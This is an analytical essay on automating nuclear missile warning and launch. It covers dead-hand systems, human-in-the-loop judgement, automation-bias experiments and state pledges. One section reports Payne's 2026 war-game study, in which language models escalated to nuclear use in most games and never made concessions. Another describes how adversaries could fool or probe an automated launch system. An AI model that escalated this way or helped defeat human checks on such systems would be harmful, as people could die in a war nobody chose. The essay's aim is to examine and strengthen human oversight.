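If a false launch does 100 times as much harm as waiting, only the first row passes. The case for automatic launch would then depend on a tiny overlap between satellite and radar errors, which nobody can measure by waiting for false attack warnings. Petrov's even odds correspond to the bottom row, so he could have been right not to treat the alarm as an attack even if he was quite unsure that it was false.

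The same formula gives a much lower threshold for starting bombers' engines, which does little harm if the warning is false and may save the aircraft if it is true. If a needless alert does a hundredth as much harm as losing the bombers, a 1 percent chance of attack is enough to justify starting them. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's response in June 1980 prudent, and by this reasoning it was. Software could reasonably recommend such a step at much lower confidence than any launch, although an enemy might notice and respond.

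### Waiting has a value of its own

The threshold compares firing early with firing after impact. A third option is to wait for more evidence and still fire before the deadline for launch under attack. People found that all four alarms were false within minutes, or about half an hour at most, as they gathered more evidence. A machine that fired as soon as p crossed its threshold would give up that evidence and gain nothing, because a missile launched at minute 12 deters no better than one launched at minute 20.

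Defenders of automation could answer that a machine should wait until the last moment to decide. A fully automatic system would save the minutes that people need to pass on and carry out an order. In Blair's timeline, it could delay the decision from about minute 17 to nearly minute 22, which would help because radar evidence arrives during those minutes. But a state could gain much of this advantage by speeding up the transmission of orders and leaving the decision with the president.

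During a false alarm in 1980, Strategic Air Command ended the response by telling its crews to shut down their engines. A missile can't be recalled after launch, so a system that is right 99 times and wrong once has still started a nuclear war. Average accuracy, which makes automation attractive in other work, is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine should order a launch.

### A rule that an enemy can plan around

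An opponent who learned the launch rule could plan an attack to avoid triggering it. If the machine ignored attacks with fewer than 100 missiles, an attacker could fire 50 at the command posts. If it required both satellites and radars to detect an attack, an attacker could blind the radars first.

To make the system harder to disable, a designer might have it treat the loss of a sensor, or of contact with the leadership, as a sign of attack. This would also make it easier to trigger by accident, because a cut cable or a solar storm can silence a radar or a command post too. A human commander faces the same ambiguity but can send somebody to check, call an ally or ask the other side what is happening.

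A third party that wanted to start a war between two enemies would only have to fool the machine, rather than officers who could confer and ask who stood to benefit. An opponent could also probe the system in peacetime to learn how it responds. The more authority the machine had, the more reason others would have to deceive it, since fooling one that only advises people would achieve much less.

### Two machines reacting to each other

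After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might appear on Soviet warning screens, lead to a Soviet alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

Suppose both sides automate their alerts, and each answers the other's latest step with a stronger one with probability r. If it takes four such answers to get from a first false alert to a launch, the chance of getting there is r⁴. This is about 6 percent if r is 0.5, and about 66 percent if r is 0.9. The sensors could be equally accurate in both cases. What changes is the number of chances to stop, and people who pause to ask what is going on lower r. (The figures are illustrative, and real alerts would not follow such a simple pattern.)

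Neither state could test how the two systems would interact, because each would keep its software secret. Engineers might show that their own system behaved sensibly on every recorded event and still not know how it would behave against a foreign system designed to respond to it.

Financial markets have already had a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. A five-second pause in one futures market came just before the recovery, and exchanges later cancelled many of the trades. Automated nuclear systems on opposing sides would have no shared exchange to pause them and no way to cancel a launch.

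### What happened in Payne's simulated crises

The closest public experiment tested language models rather than warning systems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the change was an accident.

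| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Games with at least some use of tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons | 95% |
| Games that reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 76% |
| Times a model reached all-out nuclear war | 3 |
| Games with at least one accident | 86% |
| Nuclear-level actions after which the opponent de-escalated | 25% of 268 |
| Times a model chose any of the eight concessions | 0 |

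Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Payne attributes the other two cases to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 past the action it had chosen, although some of his footnotes describe those cases as GPT-5.2's own choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. This is worrying because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

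The game's rules may also explain some of the escalation, because they rewarded it. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made concessions would usually lose. The models also had no real population to protect. Payne did not have people play the game for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because there were only 21 games and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

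None of these figures measures the performance of a missile-warning classifier. Payne's models read a written account of a crisis and chose a strategy against an opponent, whereas a classifier only estimates whether sensor measurements come from a missile. Its important errors are missed missiles and false tracks, neither of which Payne tested. The 95 percent figure is not a false-alarm rate, and the language models' behavior in this game is not evidence of how well a classifier would work.

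The experiment is more relevant to a language model that advises a leader or summarises a crisis. Even there, it is a reason to test models under time pressure, but it does not predict what they would recommend. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### The case for a dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI-based system, with responses chosen in advance, that would detect an attack, decide on the reply and direct the forces. They feared that hypersonic weapons and other new technology would leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy that thought it could kill the president before any order went out might be tempted to try.

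The argument for automating retaliation deserves serious consideration. A threat of retaliation deters only if the enemy believes that somebody will survive to carry it out and will choose to do so. A machine spread over many hardened sites might be harder to destroy than a president is to kill, and fear would not stop it from launching. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. Human judgement has also been less reliable than the avoided disasters suggest. Petrov thought the odds were even that the warning he saw was real, and Brzezinski was ready to retaliate against missiles that didn't exist.

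Lowther and McGiffin can also object that the launch threshold leaves out deterrence. It applies to a single decision to fire, but a standing policy of automatic retaliation might prevent attacks. A fairer test is whether the machine would prevent more wars than it started. In the earlier example there were 100 attacks in ten million days. If the radar repeated 10 percent of the satellites' false warnings, a machine that fired on double warnings would start 100 wars in that period, so it would have to deter every attack to prevent as many wars as it started. If the radar's errors were unrelated to the satellites', the machine would start a war about once in 100 million days and would need to deter only one attack in 1,000.

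The dead-hand argument is not absurd, but it depends on an error rate that nobody can demonstrate and on deterrence beyond what existing forces provide. American submarines already threaten an attacker with retaliation, so the machine would add little deterrence except against an attempt to kill everyone who could order the submarines to launch.

Governments can also address that danger by relying on people rather than machines, with measures such as successors and airborne command posts. Each British prime minister also writes letters, kept in safes aboard the missile submarines, telling the commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These arrangements keep retaliation possible without letting a warning start it. A submarine commander who opens the letter has time to confirm that the government is gone.

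### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something closer to a dead hand, called Perimeter, but it differed from Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Their system would apparently have to act on warning, because it was meant to respond within the shrinking time before impact. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter as semi-automatic and lists the conditions for its use, which included nuclear explosions and lost contact with political and military leaders. A few officers deep in a bunker could then launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

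Waiting for explosions removes most of the base-rate problem. None of the four false alarms involved an explosion, and a system that waited for one would not launch because of sunlight on clouds or a bad chip. It could still be wrong about who was responsible, or mistake an accident with a single weapon for the start of a war.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, later argued that leaders who trusted the system had no need to fire on an uncertain warning. They could switch it on and wait, knowing that their deaths would not prevent retaliation. This is the best argument for any dead hand, and it makes sense for leaders who might have only minutes of warning. But leaders who doubted the system would still feel pressure to fire early, and they would also have a partly automated launch system in place.

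Perimeter was less useful for deterring the United States because the Soviet government kept it secret. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders, which was the purpose Yarynich stressed.

Most of what is known about the human role comes from former Soviet officials and researchers who interviewed them, including David Hoffman and Blair. In Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Blair was still uneasy that so much automation left the decision with so few people. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still active, but Russia has not published Perimeter's current launch conditions or said whether the officers are still part of the system.

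The evidence therefore does not support the popular image of Perimeter as a machine that would launch a nuclear strike without human help, at least for the Soviet version. But the officers in the bunker would have been cut off from their leaders while nuclear weapons exploded above them and the system indicated that the conditions for launch had been met. It is not publicly known whether they had instructions to decide for themselves or only to carry out the last step.

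## Does a human in the loop exercise real judgement?

The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had to take the last step themselves, but they may not have had much choice. The same doubt applies to any system with a human in the loop, because a person whose approval is required may still be unable to tell a good warning from a bad one. NTI (2025), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports its science advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

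Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with this bias may act on a false alert (an error of commission) or miss a real missile because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Both definitions assume that somebody knows how reliable the machine is. Engineers can measure its reliability for missile tracks but not for attack assessment. In the earlier worked example, an officer who dismissed every peacetime satellite warning would have been right about 91 percent of the time, so that distrust would have been reasonable.

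### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on a military task with an unusually large sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged from the wings and tail of pictured aircraft whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds with feedback. Then, in each of ten test rounds, they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, received advice and could change their answer.

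The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training. The advice was right half the time, whatever the description. These three factors gave eight combinations, and a ninth condition had no advice.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since the advice would contradict their first answer about half the time, they changed it in up to 46 percent of disagreements. They were slightly more likely to change their answer when the pictures were harder.

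Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on the effect of AI background, a combined score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but the figure for the highest scores may rest on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

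Changing an answer can also be reasonable. In the practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to switch on hearing that well-tested software disagrees. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background improved their answers about half the time when they followed contrary advice, compared with nearly 70 percent of the time for those with the most.

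Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary people by saying that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect those personnel to behave differently from the participants. That is a weak basis for predicting what a missile-warning officer would do. The participants saw ten pictures, had no colleagues to consult and risked nothing by being wrong. A warning officer has trained for the job, works in a team and may have watched the same software sort thousands of tracks. Training might make the officer more critical of the software, but months of correct outputs might have the opposite effect.

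### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had attended university. The comparison included only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Comparable public | Cadets |
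|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow the software into a mistake. This is encouraging, and it contradicts the earlier assumption that military personnel would behave like everyone else. Why they did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but they found no effect of AI background or practice score on whether a person followed wrong advice in their statistical model. West Point's selection of students may also have played a part, and cadets may have taken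 a military test more seriously.

Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets reject correct advice as often as civilians do. The published counts don't support this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The table has 516, so it evidently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 rounds where the AI was right. If their first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of those 229 rounds, so there was no advice to reject.

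The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, whereas the comparable civilians hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-judged trust. But in this experiment, the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. The result may instead show that trained people pay attention to claims of reliability and can be misled by claims they cannot check.

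The study has other limits that matter for missile warning. Its participants were cadets rather than experienced officers, and they worked alone. The design could not detect errors of omission, such as overlooking a real missile that a filter had marked as false. Other surveys of military personnel, by Lushenko and Sparrow, measured attitudes and found some trust in AI but conservative views about how far to use it. No public experiment appears to have tested serving missile-warning crews with AI advice.

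### Two shootdowns and two kinds of mistake

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns to human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Units normally relied on the automated settings, which made the error more dangerous.

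The crews had little time to discover the mistake. According to the British inquiry, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and its training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms. The crews also had good reason to believe the software, because a real missile of that kind might have killed them. Automation bias is a fair description of what happened, but it leaves out the role of the commanders and trainers who had made it normal to accept the classification.

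On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had just left, and linked it to the airliner. Kahn and colleagues simplify the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

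The crew therefore mostly misread accurate data. It is unclear whether they distrusted the computer, so the case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. They were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, and they launched their missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Reasoning from expectations helped Petrov, who dismissed a warning of five missiles because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Knowledge of the wider situation is one of the main things people can add to a warning system, but it helps only if their expectations are right.

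Telling crews to trust their software less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have corrected the reports that Flight 655 was descending. In both cases, someone needed to check the conclusion against the original data but had very little time.

### What Shanahan means by "epistemic capture"

An officer who shows automation bias could have checked the machine's answer but did not. In his September 2026 speech, Shanahan warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. Given his wider concern that AI could change what commanders believe, the term appears to describe a leader who keeps full authority over a decision while software determines which facts reach him. Even a careful leader would then have nothing to check the software's account against.

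Suppose a fusion system receives a strong satellite detection but no radar echo. If it shows the president's advisers a map with a missile on it, they may spend their time discussing how to respond. If it shows them the satellite report beside an empty radar screen, they are more likely to ask why the two disagree. In both cases, the advisers have the same legal powers and the software makes no recommendation.

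Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the related term "epistemic delegation" for states' dependence on private companies' systems to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. A company can influence these decisions without replacing the commander, because its product affects which threats look important and which options look possible.

A near-miss in spring 2026 shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. CNN first reported the incident, citing four anonymous sources. According to The Maritime Executive's retelling, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn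 this into a standard intelligence report. Commanders had no visible reason to treat the report differently from any other, and they prepared to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying information and stopped the operation.

Neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned has issued an official statement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had full authority and were using it on a false premise. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese commentary, is more hopeful, arguing that the human in the loop worked because officials checked again minutes before the operation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, treats the same event as evidence that human oversight is not enough.

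Both have a point. People did prevent the boarding, but they did it by rechecking the evidence after the operation had been approved and aircraft were already in the air. They also had more time than a missile's flight would allow, because a cargo ship moves slowly and the military could wait to board it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement, especially on a nuclear launch. This is quite persuasive when the machine is advising on what to do, since a president may have strong views on retaliation and reject a recommended strike. But few presidents could judge for themselves whether a hot spot on an infrared image is a missile, so self-confidence offers much less protection when AI misinterprets the warning data.

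False warnings can also sway human judgement without AI. Two mistaken phone calls convinced Brzezinski that the United States had to retaliate, but a third could correct them because it drew on other warning systems. If software gave every caller and every display the same combined assessment, that kind of correction would no longer be possible.

### Minab

The strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 often comes up in this debate, but AI's role in it remains unclear. Agahi puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Keating, more cautiously, writes that outdated data probably caused the strike and that questions remain about the role of the Maven Smart System, the American military's AI-assisted command software.

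According to Keating, Bloomberg later reported that the school was one of 1,000 targets the United States struck that day with Maven's help. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This suggests that old data was a problem worth fixing, but it does not show that the software selected the school or that a person approved the target because the software had recommended it.

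If outdated data was the cause, an attentive human reviewer could still have approved the strike after checking the same outdated record. People could have made this mistake before AI existed, but faster targeting may now leave less time to notice it.

### How approval becomes a formality

A warning display with a short deadline, a single confidence score and a recommended option could leave an officer with little to do except agree.

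In Blair's timeline, the warning teams must report within three minutes of the satellites' first detection. An officer who needs two minutes to examine the satellite record and two more to question another site can't do both in that time. Presenters at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) worried more about AI outputs that people couldn't verify and that fed rapid decisions than about outputs they could verify without time pressure. INSS, a research institute at the American National Defense University, describes how a person who keeps full authority can still become a supervisor rather than a decision-maker as AI filters the options and the time for reflection shrinks.

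A single score can hide a disagreement between satellites and radar, so an officer who sees only the score can do little more than decide whether it is high enough, and a programmer could have set that threshold in advance.

An officer can accept a recommended option in one step but needs a reason to reject it, which adds pressure to accept. The officer will also look personally responsible for overruling a correct warning, but can blame the software after forwarding a false one. This effect is likely but hard to measure from the experiments above, because their participants all answered before they received any advice. A warning display that opens with the machine's conclusion might influence people more.

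More accurate software can make these problems worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. This makes sense because an operator who checks a reliable system almost never finds an error and gradually learns that checking is pointless.

The table shows how this could cancel out an improvement. The numbers are illustrative.

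| | Older software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in some period | 100 | 10 |
| Share that people catch | 99% | 80% |
| False alarms that get past both | 1 | 2 |

The better software produces a tenth as many false alarms, but twice as many get past its operators. A test of the software alone would measure only the drop in false alarms. A tenfold cut helps only if the share that people miss grows less than tenfold, which here means that operators would have to keep catching more than 90 percent of the false alarms.

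Deference can also be official policy. Keating cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza and reportedly made errors in as many as 10 percent of cases. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the reviewers may have applied their instructions correctly, and training them to be more sceptical would not help much unless the commanders also changed those instructions.

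Some writers fear that using AI will gradually weaken human judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that relying on AI takes that practice away. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites new research suggesting that people who use AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. A missile-warning crew that has forgotten how to assess a track without the software can't usefully check the software's output.

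### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested some of the proposed remedies on other tasks, but no public study has tested any of them on missile-warning crews using AI.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Access to underlying data | Tested on other tasks, with encouraging results |
| Independent second assessment | Long used in missile warning, but untested there with AI advice |
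| Displayed uncertainty | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Drills with false alarms | Indirect support only |
| Protection for people who refuse | Proposed |

Access to the underlying data is the best-supported way to help people exercise real judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs push users to think critically and verify the machine's output independently. Real cases are consistent with this. By the Pentagon's account, officers with direct sensor data recognized the 1979 alarm as false in less than a minute, and checking the underlying intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

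According to the same review, written explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. This suggests that the record of sources in the Defense Innovation Unit's request would be more useful than the explanations, provided an officer can open and understand it within a minute or so.

A second assessment helps most if the second person forms an opinion before hearing the first person's. Suppose two officers each catch 80 percent of false alarms, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch 96 percent. If the second officer hears the first one's verdict and accepts it without checking half the time, they catch only 88 percent. The benefit could shrink much further if both use the same software. It might be better to give one team the AI assessment and the other only the sensor data, then compare their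 conclusions. This would require more staff and perhaps more time, so somebody should test whether it fits into the three minutes available.

The results on displayed uncertainty are harder to interpret. The West Point experiment shows that a simple statement about reliability can change how trained people respond to advice, even when the statement is useless. A percentage on a warning display might do harm if it came from an attack model that nobody could calibrate. It would probably be safer to show what is missing, for example that no radar has yet had the object in view, because the officer can use that fact without trusting a probability. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said bad analysts have always hidden uncertainty about where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while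 knowing less about the source.

Drills with planted errors could give officers experience of catching the software's mistakes, which their ordinary work may never provide. If a serious false alarm happens once in ten years, an officer who spends three years in the post and is on duty a fifth of the time has about a 6 percent chance of being on duty for it. The Tornado inquiry's criticism of Patriot training supports such drills, as does Lyell and Coiera's finding, since planted errors would make the software's accuracy appear to vary. But too many drills could teach officers to dismiss real warnings. The drills would also need separate equipment to avoid a repeat of the 1979 alarm.

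Evaluators could test fairly cheaply whether practice with wrong AI advice improves crews' judgement. They could give some crews regular drills that include wrong advice and others ordinary training, then months later present both groups with the same mixture of real and false tracks. They should count the missiles crews miss as well as the false alarms they accept.

Protections for people who refuse orders are mostly still proposals. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) proposes checks on orders from the top, either by requiring more than one party to commit a force or by allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. He notes that introducing such checks usually requires the agreement of commanders, who often resist being constrained. In the 1970s, the US Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, after he asked how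 he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

A launch crew that refuses to turn its keys is disobeying an order, and its refusal alone would not prevent a launch, because any two of the squadron's five crews are enough. A warning officer who reports low confidence, by contrast, is doing the job. Governments could protect that officer without weakening control over nuclear weapons, for example by promising that an honest assessment will never harm an officer's career, even if it proves wrong.

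## What have nuclear-armed states already promised?

Governments' public promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the order to fire, rather than the warning report that comes before it. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. None has signed a treaty to that effect. The wording of each promise matters because a government can require a person to give the launch order and still let software select the warning data that person sees.

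### From the 2022 posture review to the Biden–Xi statement

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised "human control and involvement", rather than a human "in the loop", for almost the same actions.

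Satellites, radars and warning teams all inform the president, so the word "informing" in both texts arguably means that the promise applies from the first minute of Blair's timeline. How much it covers depends on the word "critical", which neither text defines. Taken literally, the posture review would require a person to authorise every satellite detection, although the satellites have detected launches automatically for decades. The intended meaning is presumably that a person should review the evidence before it reaches the president. "Control and involvement" is a looser standard, since a supervisor who only watches the system and can stop it might satisfy it.

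Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 became law in December 2024. The act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". That last phrase is the clearest in any of these texts. A supervisor who only fails to stop a machine has not taken a positive action, so the policy excludes a launch system with a human on the loop.

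However, the act does not cover the evidence behind the decision. If software led a president to mistake a false alarm for a real attack, the crews would still turn their keys by hand, and everyone would have complied with the policy. The act also sets no penalty. It is more durable than the posture review, because a new administration can write its own review but needs Congress to change a statute.

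The best-known promise, and the narrowest, came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The joint statement was notable coming from two rivals, but it covers only the decision itself. Neither government explained what human control would require or promised anything about early warning.

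### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution has four operative paragraphs, which are the ones that ask for or decide something.

| Paragraph | Verb | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons |
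| 2 | Urges | Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies, and put them into practice, under which such systems stay under human control and oversight and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use; also to report voluntarily on these measures, without prejudice to national security |
| 3 | Stresses | The urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures to keep that control and oversight |
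| 4 | Decides | To put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026 |

Paragraph 1 applies to the whole command system, not just the final decision. The resolution doesn't list the system's parts, so whether they include satellites and radars is a matter of interpretation. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, count systems for situational awareness as part of NC3, which would include early warning. The resolution uses the word "demands," but they point out that it is not legally binding.

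Paragraph 2 may not cover every nuclear-armed state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only five "nuclear-weapon States": the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it did not urge India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything.

The table below applies the texts to four possible uses of software. The answers are inferences from the wording, which a government's lawyers might read differently.

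| Software that... | Posture review, 2022 | US statute, 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires missiles with nobody able to stop it | Ruled out | Against policy | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| fires missiles unless a supervisor stops it | Ruled out | Against policy | Unclear | Contrary to paragraph 2 |
| hides a track it judges to be false | Ruled out if this step is "critical" | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed if people oversee the software |
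| shows leaders a single combined confidence score | Allowed if a person reviews it first | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed if people oversee the software |

No state is known to be planning either of the systems in the first two rows. The third row matters in practice because public accounts of the Space Force's false-track filter differ on whether operators see the tracks it rejects. Even the resolution might permit a filter that hides them. An officer who reviewed a sample of rejected tracks every week would be overseeing the software, but too late to respond to a real missile whose track it had hidden.

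None of the texts would rule out the combined score in the fourth row, even if it hid a disagreement between satellites and radar. Mennesson and Harjani say that states have not yet settled how to define human control or what counts as oversight.

### How the nine nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 115 to 8 on 6 November.

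| State | Vote | Reported reason | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Text omits AI's possible benefits for nuclear command | The 2022 and 2024 texts above; human involvement in major military actions (2026) |
| Britain | Against | Same as the United States | The 2022 joint statement |
| France | Against | Same as the United States | The 2022 joint statement |
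| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first | No pledge cited in the resolution |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states | The 2024 statement; AI in general must stay under human control (2026) |
| India | Abstained | None reported | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (2026) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Text covers too few risks and ignores differences between states | No pledge cited in the resolution |
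| Israel | Against | None reported | None reported |
| North Korea | Against | None reported | None reported |

The reasons in the table come from Mennesson and Harjani's summary of what delegations told the First Committee. The American, British and French objection describes the text accurately. The text's preamble mentions opportunities for AI only in verifying and supporting nuclear disarmament. It does not mention that AI might catch a false alarm or ease a warning crew's workload, which are among the better arguments for using it.

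As a reason to vote against the resolution, the objection is less convincing. Paragraph 1 takes for granted that some command systems will include AI and asks only that people control and oversee them. Britain and France had already promised human control over every action "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, which is most of what paragraph 1 asks for. They may have been unwilling to extend that promise to the entire command system, or to let states without nuclear weapons set the terms. They may also have disliked the resolution's repeated references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. (None of these motives appears among the reported reasons.)

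The same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so they seem to object specifically to the nuclear resolution. The United States opposed both resolutions, though it had supported a version of the broader one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. That warning was about the broader resolution, and the delegation gave a different reason for opposing the nuclear one.

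Russia objected on procedural grounds, because it considered a General Assembly debate premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the subject among themselves. That leaves its view of human control unstated. The resolution's preamble cites pledges by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia. This doesn't show that Russia plans to automate anything. But on the public record, Russia, which has a partly automated system for retaliation and perhaps the least warning time, has promised less than the other four states.

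Pakistan made a more substantive argument, that the resolution left out risks from AI outside the command system and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose about them. Both points have merit. AI that helped one state find another's mobile missiles, for example, could create pressure to fire early without being part of any command system. Publishing a detailed policy may also be riskier for a state that has fewer weapons and relies more on secrecy to protect them.

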